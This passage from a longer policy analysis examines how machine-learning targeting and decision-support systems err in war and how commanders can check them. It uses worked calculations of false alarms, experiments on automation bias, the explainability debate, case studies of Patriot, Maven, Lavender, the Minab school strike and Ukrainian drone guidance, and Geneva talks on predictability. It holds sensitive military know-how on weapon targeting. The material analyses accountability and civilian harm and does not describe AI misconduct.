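Kwik and van Engers, in *Algorithmic fog of war*, want developers to tell users about the weaknesses they discover. They give the example of the Patriot air-defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Later analysis found that a main cause was too little attention to finding the system's weaknesses during design. The operators therefore did not know about weaknesses they could have guarded against. Kwik and van Engers think a commander needs a reasonable understanding of how the weapon will work in the situation at hand, and short, concrete rules about where not to use it. They do not expect commanders to audit software in the field.

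Training has to supply much of that understanding. In the UNIDIR report *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Puscas (2022) warns that operators may trust a system too much or too little, and that a system which keeps learning requires further training. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, notes that no clear guidelines establish how much a commander must understand, and that armed forces use off-the-shelf products. A headquarters that buys a general-purpose product may have no military test results to pass on.

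### Why 0.9 need not mean nine chances in ten

Confidence scores often stay high on unfamiliar images. Even a well-calibrated score can mislead if the mix of objects in the field differs from the mix in the test.

Suppose half the vehicles in a test were launchers and half were civilian trucks, and that nine out of ten vehicles with a score of 0.9 really were launchers. A launcher was therefore nine times as likely as a truck to receive that score. In the district with 10 launchers among 1,000 vehicles, there are 99 civilian vehicles for every launcher. If vehicles there look as they did in the test, the odds that a vehicle with this score is a launcher are 9 to 99, or one chance in 12. The general correction is

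odds in the area = odds implied by the score × (target odds in the area / target odds in the test).

Staff can make this correction if they know roughly how common launchers were in the test and how common they are in the area, neither of which the score includes.

Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, explains that a facial recognition system gives only a likelihood that two images show the same person, never a definite yes or no. It may compare a face with one claimed identity or with everyone in a database. Suppose it wrongly matches one in 10,000 pairs of different people. A comparison with one identity will rarely produce a false match, but a search of a 20,000-name watchlist will produce two on average for a person who is not on it. These false matches will all score above the threshold, and the analyst cannot tell from the scores how many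 comparisons the system made.

### Limits on targets, area, time and engagements

A commander who cannot change the model can still limit what it encounters. Puscas describes three kinds of control that have become prominent in the Geneva talks. Users can restrict the weapon's parameters, such as the types of target it may attack, and its environment, such as the area of operation. They can also supervise the weapon during use.

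The effect of a smaller area is easy to calculate. Suppose a weapon searches 50 square kilometres with four civilian vehicles in each, and wrongly flags 2% of civilian vehicles. The expected number of false positives, or false alarms, is

50 × 4 × 0.02 = 4.

In an area of five square kilometres, it is 0.4. The table adds an intermediate area and assumes that errors are independent. The last column also assumes that each area contains one launcher, which the system has a 95% chance of detecting.

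| Area searched | Civilian vehicles | Expected false alarms | Chance of at least one false alarm | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km² | 200 | 4 | 98% | 19% |
| 20 km² | 80 | 1.6 | 80% | 37% |
| 5 km² | 20 | 0.4 | 33% | 70% |

The improvement in the last column depends on knowing where the launcher is. If the commander divides the 50 square kilometres into ten parts and searches them all, the expected total is still four false alarms. The smaller searches give the commander ten chances to stop and reconsider, but they don't make the system more accurate. Choosing a part with few civilians and good evidence of a launcher helps.

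A limit on the area a weapon searches may achieve little without a limit on time, because traffic keeps entering the area. If two new civilian vehicles enter each square kilometre every hour, a weapon that searches the five-square-kilometre area for one hour examines about 30 civilian vehicles and raises 0.6 false alarms. Over six hours it examines 80 and raises 1.6, as many as in a single quick search of 20 square kilometres.

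A limit on the number of engagements caps the damage, but it does not make the first strike lawful. Suppose the weapon carries one missile, meets the vehicles in random order and fires at the first one it flags. In the large area, the expected number of civilian vehicles struck falls from 4 to about 0.8. But the weapon still has about a 77% chance of using its only missile on a civilian vehicle and a 23% chance of hitting the launcher. In the small area, it has about an 18% chance of hitting a civilian vehicle and a 78% chance of hitting the launcher.

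Restricting target types can reduce the error rate itself. If most false alarms are civilian trucks mistaken for one type of launcher, removing that launcher from the target list might cut the rate from 2% to 0.5%, and the large area would produce one false alarm instead of four. Testers have to measure the errors for each target type before a commander can make that choice.

All these limits have military disadvantages. If there is only a 60% chance that the launcher is in the small area, the search has at least a 40% chance of failing. Shorter missions mean more launches, each of which may expose a crew to attack. An enemy who learns that the weapon ignores one type of launcher will use that type. A missed launcher may fire on soldiers or a town, so caution can also put civilians at risk.

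Limits also remove some of the reasons for using autonomy. Kwik and van Engers explain that armed forces most want autonomy for complex and changing environments, where fixed rules work badly. Yet armies have generally used autonomous systems in controlled environments. The Israeli Guardium, an unmanned ground vehicle, operated autonomously only along the border with Gaza, which was well mapped and relatively static.

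### The power to deactivate

An operator who can watch a weapon and switch it off has some protection against a bad forecast. Puscas notes that this ability matters most when conditions on the ground no longer match the plan's assumptions. The operator still has to notice the change in time. Someone who supervises 12 drones and spends five seconds on each screen sees each one once a minute. If a drone flags a bus 25 seconds before impact, the missile may hit the bus before the operator looks at that screen again.

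Kwik and van Engers identify speed and the ability to keep working without a communications link as the two main military reasons for autonomy. The power to deactivate a weapon is weakest when it must act quickly or without a link. A weapon can switch itself off when it loses contact, but then an enemy can stop it by jamming the signal. It can also switch itself off after a set time, which needs no link but cannot respond to a convoy of refugees that arrives five minutes after launch.

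In *Predictability & understanding technology*, a podcast from the campaign group Article 36, Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021) describe enthusiasm in the Geneva debate for recall and self-destruct mechanisms. They accept that these can be useful but want states first to settle what the human user must understand and control. The calculation above supports settling that first, because a deactivation switch does not reduce the number of false alarms the operator has to catch.

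### How well people catch a machine's errors

Human approval is often the main safeguard against false alarms from decision-support systems. According to IAPS's policy paper *AI Decision Support Systems*, these systems have escaped close scrutiny because policymakers assume they preserve human judgement. Whether that assumption is right depends on how often people reject wrong advice, which researchers have begun to measure.

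*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes two simulations of drone strikes, with 135 and 423 participants. Each participant saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave a random opinion, and the participant could change their answer before deciding whether to fire.

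When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases in the first experiment and 67.3% in the second. Their first answers were right in 72.1% and 65.0% of trials, but after the robot disagreed, accuracy was only 53.8% and 41.3%. The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes, and they could take as long as they liked to decide. But they never learned whether their earlier answers had been right, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task did not resemble real military identification.

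In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to judge from the wings and tail of a partly hidden aircraft whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 members of the public of similar age and education, from the nine-country survey used in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023).

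In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to find the right answer, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and the public did so in 9.0%. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjustment for age, practice scores and other differences. The cadets were also much better at the task, with 77% accuracy in practice against the public's 52%. Their training may explain why they resisted bad advice more often, but the study cannot establish this, and the two surveys took place three years apart.

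Both groups also failed to switch to correct advice in about 45% of trials, which Kahn and colleagues interpret as a sign of distrust. But they analysed 516 cadet trials, close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524), so the 45% probably includes many people whose first answer was already right and did not need to change.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. Test evidence is worth considering, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. An instructor's claim that a system is well tested may increase reliance on it even where the tests do not apply.

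In the third experiment, reported in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues showed 81 Australian trainee officers videos in 2024 of a person approaching friendly soldiers and asked whether to shoot. The person drew either a weapon or a harmless object, such as a camera or phone. Some clips had correct labels of the kind that recognition software produces, some had wrong labels, and some had none. The labels had no significant effect on the decisions, even in a second round with darker, blurred footage.

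This does not establish that labels are harmless. Only 27 people took part in the blurred round, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The clips lasted about 20 seconds, and some participants felt no urgency. Many also reported that they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake, but users in war often do not learn about mistakes for days, if ever.

The experiments' results probably differed in large part because of what people could see for themselves. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory to compare with the robot's opinion, whereas the cadets could look at a tail or a rifle. An analyst studying a few blurred pixels from a satellite may be closer to the position of Holbrook's participants. In the 50-square-kilometre search, a reviewer who approved 8% of the four false alarms would leave an average of 0.3 on the list, and one who approved 67%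 would leave 2.7. These rates come from artificial tasks and do not predict how reviewers in a real headquarters would perform, but they show how much the value of a reviewer's approval can vary.

People can also trust machines too little. In an experiment described in a Carnegie Endowment account (2026), participants were more willing to approve strikes based on information from human intelligence officers than from a decision-support system. The account's author, who ran the experiment with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, argues that claims about automation bias in targeting often lack evidence. A rule that always favours human judgement would not have prevented the deaths when the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Kahn and colleagues recall that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian.

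### Speed, volume and what the list leaves out

Reviewers have limited time, and software can quickly propose more targets than they can examine carefully. Two analysts on a ten-hour shift have 1,200 minutes between them. If the system proposes 60 targets, they can spend 20 minutes on each. If it proposes 800, they have a minute and a half. They could keep to 20 minutes and leave 740 proposals unexamined, but a headquarters that measures output may press them to approve more. Reports that officers in Gaza had only seconds per target made this concern prominent, though Kahn and colleagues think those reports are probably wrong.

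More accurate software may make human review of targets less reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 literature review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. An analyst who has approved 98 correct targets in a row has learned that checking rarely changes anything. The army can counter this by inserting cases with known answers into the queue and measuring how many errors each reviewer catches, which would also show how much protection approval gives.

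Commanders also approve only what the system shows them. War on the Rocks (2026) describes a "triage trap", in which software selects one best target and filters out competing explanations before the commander sees them. This differs from ordinary automation bias, in which the commander sees several possibilities but gives too much weight to the machine's choice. Suppose a program combines phone data and images and displays only "launcher, 0.94", although it gave "irrigation truck" a score just below the cut-off for display. Even a careful reviewer could not learn from that entry that the alternative existed. Showing the next-best label and the evidence against the first would take little screen space.

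### When a second check is independent

A human check, like a second scan, adds evidence only if it can fail independently of the first scan. If the software mistakes pipes on a truck for launch tubes, an analyst who sees the same image with a box around the pipes may repeat the mistake. Drone footage of the truck from the side, or a villager who knows its owner, can correct it.

In the large search area, the system flags an average of 0.95 launchers and four civilian vehicles, so 19% of its flags are correct. Suppose a second check confirms 90% of the launchers and 10% of the civilian vehicles. If its errors are independent of the first system's, 0.86 launchers and 0.4 civilian vehicles remain, and the share of correct flags rises to 68%. Now suppose three of the four civilian vehicles are trucks carrying pipes, which the second check also mistakes for launchers. About 3.1 civilian vehicles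 then remain, and the share rises only to 22%. In both cases, the file records that two checks confirmed the target.

Pieces of evidence can depend on each other in ways that are hard to see. A human source may seem independent even though an officer asked about "the launcher in the orchard" after the software had labelled it. Two databases may both have copied an entry from a third. A drone crew sent to confirm a launcher may interpret an unclear shape as one. A commander can detect some of this by asking where each piece of evidence came from and whether anyone who supplied it already knew the software's output.

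As a precaution, analysts can record their own judgement before they see the system's advice. This is not enough by itself, because Holbrook's participants also answered first and then usually deferred when the advice disagreed with them. But it leaves a record of every disagreement, and an army can require a third person to examine those cases with new evidence. Holbrook and colleagues also suggest giving people time to deliberate before the advice appears, which reduced excessive trust in an experiment on planning meals.

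Evidence from medicine suggests that people contribute most when they have information the software lacks. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) gave professional radiologists different kinds of help with past cases. AI predictions did not improve their performance on average, but information about the patient's background, which the AI lacked, did. In targeting, the equivalent might be a report that a market has moved or that local farmers have started using army-surplus trucks. An analyst with such information has much more to add than one who has only the image and the machine's label.

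### Whether commanders need an explanation

"Explainable AI" refers to methods for giving people reasons for the outputs of models whose workings they cannot follow. A common method is a heatmap, which colours the parts of an image that most affected the label. Specialists disagree about whether lawful use requires such explanations or whether a good track record is enough.

Kwik and van Engers argue that opacity can make several legal duties hard to fulfil. A commander has to anticipate how crowds, terrain and enemy countermeasures will affect the weapon. If developers do not understand the model, they cannot find all its hidden faults or list the conditions to avoid. After a violation, a state must act to prevent another, which is difficult if nobody knows the cause and hundreds of identical systems may share the fault. Users may also escape blame by arguing that they could not have foreseen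 the result.

They conclude that using a fully opaque system could violate IHL. They want developers to build in enough transparency to find weaknesses before an attack, but they do not ask for an explanation at the moment of attack. They suggest that a commander can probably manage with an account of how inputs affect outputs.

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that people can use a weapon responsibly if they can reliably predict when it will work and when it will fail, even if they cannot say why. Soldiers already use other equipment this way. He compares opaque AI to animals used in combat, whose handlers learn through long practice how a particular animal behaves. He thinks training people just as closely with a particular system is more valuable than explanations, which mainly help engineers design the system and investigate faults.

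He also argues that explanations can do harm. When a weapon operates without supervision, nobody reads them, and a list of every possible explanation prepared before launch would be too long to use. A supervised system can display explanations, but the operator may have only seconds to read one. Explanations can also mislead. In an example he takes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, a heatmap for the label "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as one for "transverse flute" on the same picture of a dog. An operator who saw only the first might have found it convincing. Puscas likewise warns that explanation dashboards add complexity that can weaken control.

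Minor and colleagues are stricter and would prohibit a weapon if its user cannot describe the external conditions that will trigger force. The user need not read the code, but for some learned models the best description anyone can give is that the weapon attacks things that look like tanks, which they do not consider a real explanation. Wood could reply that a user with a long record of the weapon's performance knows much more, including how often it has mistaken tractors for tanks on similar terrain.

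### A flood that the tests did not cover

The disagreement matters most outside the tested conditions. Suppose a system has worked for two years in a dry valley, wrongly flagging only 0.5% of civilian vehicles, and its crew knows well how it behaves. Then the river floods, light reflects off the water, and farmers load pumps and long pipes onto trucks.

The two-year record gives no error rate for these conditions. Wood accepts that training cannot cover every situation, but points out that nobody can predict exactly what human soldiers will do on a mission either. A well-trained crew might recognise the flood as unfamiliar and stop relying on the system. That answer is persuasive for a flood, which anyone can see, but weaker for a change that affects the model's output and seems unimportant to people, such as a slightly different camera angle.

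A good record does not guarantee that a person will perform well in new conditions either. When an oddly shaped camera replaced the rifle in clear footage, the Australian trainees' estimated chance of a correct decision fell from 94% to 32%, and they usually remained confident when they were wrong. But human mistakes are easier for a commander to anticipate, because a lifetime's experience of how people misjudge things can suggest that someone might mistake an odd camera for a gun, whereas few commanders would guess that a model depends on the colour of the soil.

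An explanation produced during the flood might not help. A heatmap could correctly show that the model responded to long tubes on the back of a truck, and the analyst might approve the target because launchers have tubes, even though pipes look similar. An explanation during development could have been much more useful. If engineers had found that the model relied partly on dry ground around the vehicle, they could have prohibited its use on wet ground before the river rose. Kwik and van Engers have the better argument in this case, but Wood's is stronger within thoroughly tested conditions.

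Even with the engineers' finding, the commander would not know how many trucks the system will mislabel in the flood. To find out, the commander could suspend strikes that depend on the system and let it run while drone crews identify the same vehicles without seeing its labels. If it wrongly flagged none of 150 independently chosen civilian vehicles, the rule of three would put its error rate in the flood below 2% with 95% confidence. At that rate, searching 50 square kilometres could still produce up to four false alarms, so the limits on area and time would have to remain. If the water falls before the crews have checked enough vehicles, the commander will have to decide on other evidence.

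## The record of use in war

Armed forces have published very little about how machine-learning targeting systems performed in earlier wars, although commanders could learn a good deal from that record when they meet conditions the tests did not cover. Most public knowledge of these systems comes from journalists, anonymous officials and researchers who count casualties. Their accounts often conflict with official statements, and few include enough data to calculate an error rate.

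### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

One of the best-investigated cases of automated misclassification involved hand-written rules rather than machine learning. During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March 2003 and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, partly because its criteria for such missiles were too broad. The Tornado's identification signal was not working, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

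The fault lay in the classification rules, the human check and the policy. Crews had trained to react quickly and trust the system, which the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, described in 2005 as largely automatic. The board also estimated the number of opportunities for such an error. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties past some 60 batteries, so the batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With two million observations, two shootdowns would be an error rate of one in a million.

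### Maven's accuracy figures

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to train models that recognise people, vehicles and buildings in drone video. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the Maven Smart System as an output of that project. The system, built by the company Palantir, combines many sources of data and helps staff plan strikes. An accuracy figure for the recognition models does not measure the performance of the whole system.

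Project Maven first used its models in combat in December 2017, on video from ScanEagle drones in the Middle East. After a week, the models identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. IBTimes UK reported that the models sometimes mislabelled objects and that analysts in the field corrected them so that the software could learn.

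Bloomberg reported in early 2024 that analysts of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven. In snow, Maven's figure fell to about 30% or less. The drop from 80% in 2017 to 60% in 2024 does not show that the models got worse, because the objects, the images and probably the scoring differed.

The 2024 figures seem to describe the share of tanks that analysts and Maven each found. They don't include how often Maven labelled other objects, such as buses, as tanks, so they can't be used to calculate its precision. They also don't show how well analysts perform with Maven. If analysts look only at what Maven flags, they will find at most 60% of the tanks, compared with 84% unaided. If they search every image themselves and use Maven as a second search, and the two miss tanks independently, they will find about 94% (1 − 0.16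 × 0.40).

These figures are probably out of date. In *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which now runs Maven's image recognition, lists improving the models "to meet or exceed" human performance among the programme's achievements. The agency gives no figures and does not mention snow, so its statement cannot replace the 2024 comparison.

One strike shows how a correct detection may still lead to civilian deaths. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria. Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars, that Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack on it. The survivor, who lost an arm, said that he and his two friends, who died, were farm workers on their way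 home. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review.

If the survivor's account is right, the model correctly detected a vehicle, as its developers built it to do, so a test of vehicle detection would count Barisha as a success. The error would then lie in the decision to treat the vehicle as hostile.

### Civilian harm in Somalia

Maven reached Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017, after the United States had been carrying out raids and drone strikes in the country for over a decade. Shabibi compares the periods before and after its arrival and concludes that civilian harm increased and that there is no evidence the software reduced it. Shabibi could not compare strikes made with and without Maven because the public record does not show which strikes used it.

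A rise in civilian deaths between periods could be due to an increase in strikes rather than to Maven. Common Dreams reports a count of 48 American airstrikes in Somalia during Barack Obama's eight years as president, or six a year, and 63 in 2019 alone. If each strike had killed 0.2 civilians on average, with or without Maven, the expected toll would have risen from 1.2 deaths a year to 12.6. Even if Maven had halved the deaths per strike, the expected toll in 2019 would have been 6.3, about five times the earlier average.

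Policy also changed in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, when President Trump relaxed the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia. Looser rules could raise the harm per strike, so the number of deaths per strike would not isolate the software's effect either. If commanders used Maven mainly for difficult cases, such as moving vehicles, those strikes might have killed more civilians even without the software.

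The size of any change in civilian deaths also depends on whose count is used. By February 2020, US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties from hundreds of strikes and raids in Somalia, according to The Intercept (2020). Its internal files for the first half of 2019 listed seven reports of attacks that had allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians. Airwars later estimated that 92 to 167 civilians had been killed from 2007 onwards. The two acknowledged victims were a woman and a child who died in a strike near El Buur in April 2018, four months after Maven arrived. The Intercept (2023) published the Pentagon's investigation of that strike, but no public information links the strike to Maven.

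Shabibi's weaker conclusion, that there is no evidence of a reduction, is therefore easier to accept than the suggestion that Maven caused an increase. A better study would compare strikes with and without the software in the same months, under the same rules and against similar targets, but only the US military has the records to do this.

### Lavender in Gaza

Lavender, an Israeli system, reportedly scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to armed groups and flagged about 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war. The main public account is an April 2024 article in *+972 Magazine* by the journalist Yuval Abraham, who relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Sowemimo (2026), in *Autonomous Decision-Making in Armed Conflict*, summarises the reported inputs, which include phone contacts, being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, and frequent changes of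 phone or address. Sowemimo accepts that much of the technical detail in such reporting cannot be verified.

According to Abraham's sources, about two weeks into the war the army manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had flagged and found that about 90% belonged to an armed group. If the sample contained 300 people, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 7% to 14%. Among 37,000 flagged people, that would be about 2,600 to 5,100 people wrongly flagged.

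That calculation assumes that the share of errors stayed the same as the list changed, which is doubtful. One officer told Abraham that the list's length depended on where the army set the threshold, so a later, longer list may have contained a larger share of errors. The check also compared the software's results with the army's own definition of a member. A source who had worked with the developers objected that the training data included civil defence workers as "Hamas operatives". If the checkers used the same loose definition, they would have counted a flagged civil defence worker as a correct result.

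The 10% error rate covers only the identification of members, and strikes could also go wrong because the army mislocated the target. The sources described people who passed their phones to relatives, and homes that the air force bombed when the intended target was not inside. If nine in ten flagged people were members and the army located nine in ten of those correctly, only 81% of strikes would have reached a member. The deaths of family members alongside a target raise a separate question of proportionality.

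The reported human check could have caught few of these errors. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was male, because the armed groups have few if any women in their military wings. Most people wrongly flagged as fighters would presumably also be men, so they would pass this check. At 20 seconds per person, one officer could go through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

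The Israeli military disputes the central claims. It said in April 2024 that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. Under its directives, analysts must examine each target independently.

Both sides therefore agree that analysts used a system that combined intelligence on suspected members. They disagree about whether it made predictions and whether officers treated its output as a decision. If Abraham's sources are right, the fault lay partly in the training labels but much more in the policy, since the army knew of a 10% error rate and accepted it with almost no further checking. By the military's account, its analysts made the errors in the strikes. The military has not released records of individual approvals, which could settle the question.

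### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported 168 dead. Just Security notes that the United States is the only country in the conflict known to operate Tomahawks.

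The American government has not formally accepted responsibility. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said in March that the matter was under investigation and that American forces "never target civilians" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The head of US Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had still not released its findings by late November.

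Leaks from the American inquiry and independent reporting both indicate that the main cause was old data. The school stood fewer than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been inside its perimeter. Air Force Times reports that satellite images show a wall separating the two by 2016, and the school had its own website. American target records still classified the site as military.

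The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a *Los Angeles Times* report that an American intelligence analyst flagged the change in 2019. The analyst's tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the site several times without updating the entry. The images they used were reportedly seven years old, which would date them to about 2019, three years after the wall was up. If both reports are right, the age of the images alone does not explain the mistake.

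**The role of AI.** The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators were examining whether AI or other data-processing programs had contributed to the error behind the school strike in Iran. A week later, Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed human analysts. These sources said the base would have been on a target list that people had compiled over decades.

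In October, Bloomberg published a fuller account, citing people involved in the internal review. According to EconoTimes' summary, the Maven Smart System took the site from the outdated records and recommended it as a target for the first day, and some Central Command staff trusted the recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site, an omission Bloomberg linked to staff cuts and decisions about the specialists' role. The Pentagon maintains that Maven does not itself select targets and cannot correct the official databases, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

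These accounts are compatible. The March sources explain where the error came from, and the October sources explain how it passed through the software and the people using it. In neither account does a recognition model label the school a barracks. On the available evidence, the fault lay first in the data, then in the human check, and also in policies that left some safeguards optional or understaffed. The claim that staff relied too heavily on Maven is credible, but it rests on anonymous sources and the Pentagon has not confirmed it.

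A wrong database entry can lead to a mistaken strike even if the recognition model makes no errors. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If 0.5% of the entries for those targets were materially out of date, about five strikes would have hit the wrong kind of place. Faster planning does not by itself raise that percentage, but it increases the number of strikes and leaves less time to notice errors.

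Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made the mistake behind the US strike on the Minab school in Iran, since comparing satellite images or searching the internet could have revealed the school. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that if planners fed in outdated information, the failure was preventable, because targeting platforms let them choose their data sources and flag old data. Central Command, the Pentagon and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, including functions that flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian.

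It is easy to design a check that would have caught a known mistake, but a useful check must also avoid raising so many alarms that staff ignore them. If it questioned 5% of correct entries, a list of 1,000 targets would produce about 50 false alarms, and an analyst would have to review each one on the busiest day of the war. That workload seems reasonable, but no published results show how often the new functions find real errors or raise false alarms.

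The UN mission reported in September that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to the Associated Press's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission based this finding on recklessness in verifying the target, which it called "beyond mere negligence", as quoted by Anzalone (2026) in *UN Report*. The finding therefore does not imply that the planners knew they were aiming at a school. The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

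Human Rights Watch (2026) had already argued in March that the strike was not "a blameless mistake", because the military had clearly failed to take all feasible precautions. Neither argument depends on what Maven did. If old records, a visible wall and a public website were all available, a commander had reason to check the target again, regardless of whether the recommendation came from software or a colleague.

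### Machine vision on Ukrainian drones

Ukrainian forces use machine vision widely on small attack drones, mostly to steer them to targets that pilots have already chosen. A pilot flies the drone by video link, finds a target and locks the software on to it. The software then steers for the last few hundred metres, so the drone can continue if jamming cuts the link. In this mode, the software tracks the selected patch of the image without identifying whether it shows a tank.

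The most widely cited figures come from Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, who estimated in March 2025 that autonomous guidance raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to about 70–80%. On average, a unit needs almost seven drones per hit at a 15% hit rate and between one and two at 75%. The figures do not come from a controlled trial, so the improvement may also reflect more skilled crews, easier targets or better drones.

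Other evidence supports the lower figure for drones flown by hand. In February 2025, the British institute RUSI estimated that 60–80% of Ukrainian first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the sector of the front and the crew's skill. Jakub Jajcay, a former volunteer in a Ukrainian drone unit, reported in *War on the Rocks* in June 2025 that 43% of his unit's sorties hit the intended target. When he included missions the unit declined because of weather, jamming or technical faults, the rate was 20–30%.

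Jajcay's two figures show how much a hit rate depends on what counts as an attempt. If 100 sorties produced 43 hits and the broader rate was 25%, then commanders requested about 172 missions and the unit declined about 72. A supplier who counts only drones that took off in good weather could report a far higher rate than a commander would experience over a month.

Machine vision can guide a drone through jamming near the target, but the pilot must first get close enough to see the target and lock on. Fog, snow and darkness hide the target from an ordinary camera, and wind can keep a small drone on the ground. The software may also lose a vehicle that passes behind smoke or trees, or begin to follow something else.

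President Zelensky reported in January 2026 that Ukrainian drones had hit about 820,000 targets during 2025, each recorded on video. This is an unusually large collection of confirmed hits, but the total does not include the number of attempts, which is needed to calculate a hit rate. It also does not distinguish drones with machine vision from those without.

Even a precise hit rate would mainly measure reliability, not distinction, because a drone that follows a civilian van as its pilot instructed counts as a hit. Such mistakes may be rarer along much of the front line, where few civilians remain, than in a busy town.

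### What the record leaves out

The table sets out how much of an error rate can be calculated in each case.

| Case | Errors or hits on record | Number of attempts or cases | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 2003 | Two friendly aircraft shot down | Probably millions of observations | No |
| Maven tests, early 2024 | About 40% of tanks not identified | Not published | Yes, 60% against 84% |
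| Somalia | Disputed civilian deaths | Strikes per year, but not which used Maven | No |
| Lavender | About 10% of a sample | Several hundred people, reportedly | No |
| First day of the Iran war | At least one school | More than 1,000 targets | No |
| Ukrainian drones, 2025 | 70–80% hits, estimated | Not published | Yes, 10–20% for piloted drones, also estimated |

The most useful missing evidence is a record of each strike. It would include what the software proposed, the score it gave, the data it used, how long a person reviewed the proposal, whether that person changed anything, and what investigators later found at the site. With such records, an army could calculate how many proposals were wrong and how many of those the reviewers caught. The known cases cannot substitute for these records because they are not a random sample. Minab became known through videos, journalists and the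 deaths of many children, while a wrong strike on a single truck in a remote valley may never become public.

Some of this information exists but remains secret. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the American military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. In other cases, nobody may have looked. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the American government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that checking the result matters more than whether a human or a machine decides. Without such checks, he argued, an army cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

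A fair comparison also needs the error rate of targeting by people alone, which was far from zero. In the mid-2010s, long before Maven recommended targets in Iran, some American target data used in Syria were 10 or 20 years old, according to The Decoder's account of the *Los Angeles Times* report. The comparison also has to include the number of strikes. If planners working by hand choose 200 targets and get 0.5% of them wrong, they make one wrong strike. If software helps them choose 1,000 and the error rate falls to 0.2%, they make two.

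## Whether the law requires predictability

No IHL treaty explicitly requires predictability. States agree that the ordinary rules of attack apply to autonomous weapons, but they disagree about whether those rules already oblige an attacker to use only weapons with foreseeable effects, and whether a new rule should do so. They have debated both questions in Geneva, in the Group of Governmental Experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The talks cover autonomous weapons but not most decision-support software, although anyone who plans an attack with such software also needs to foresee the attack's effects.

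### What the existing rules imply

The argument that existing law requires predictability starts from what a commander must do before an attack. On 3 September 2026, Switzerland's delegate asked how anyone could comply with IHL, for example in assessing collateral damage, without being able to anticipate a system's effects. The United Nations published the remark in an automatic transcript, which is not an official record.

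Pakistan's delegate had given a fuller version the day before, according to the United Nations transcript for 2 September. The draft under discussion asked people to decide, from a weapon's anticipated effects, whether using it would comply with IHL. This requires predictability, because they must be able to anticipate the weapon's behaviour, and reliability, because their decision means something only if the weapon then behaves that way consistently. Accountability depends on traceability and explainability, because investigators need to reconstruct what the system did and why after an attack.

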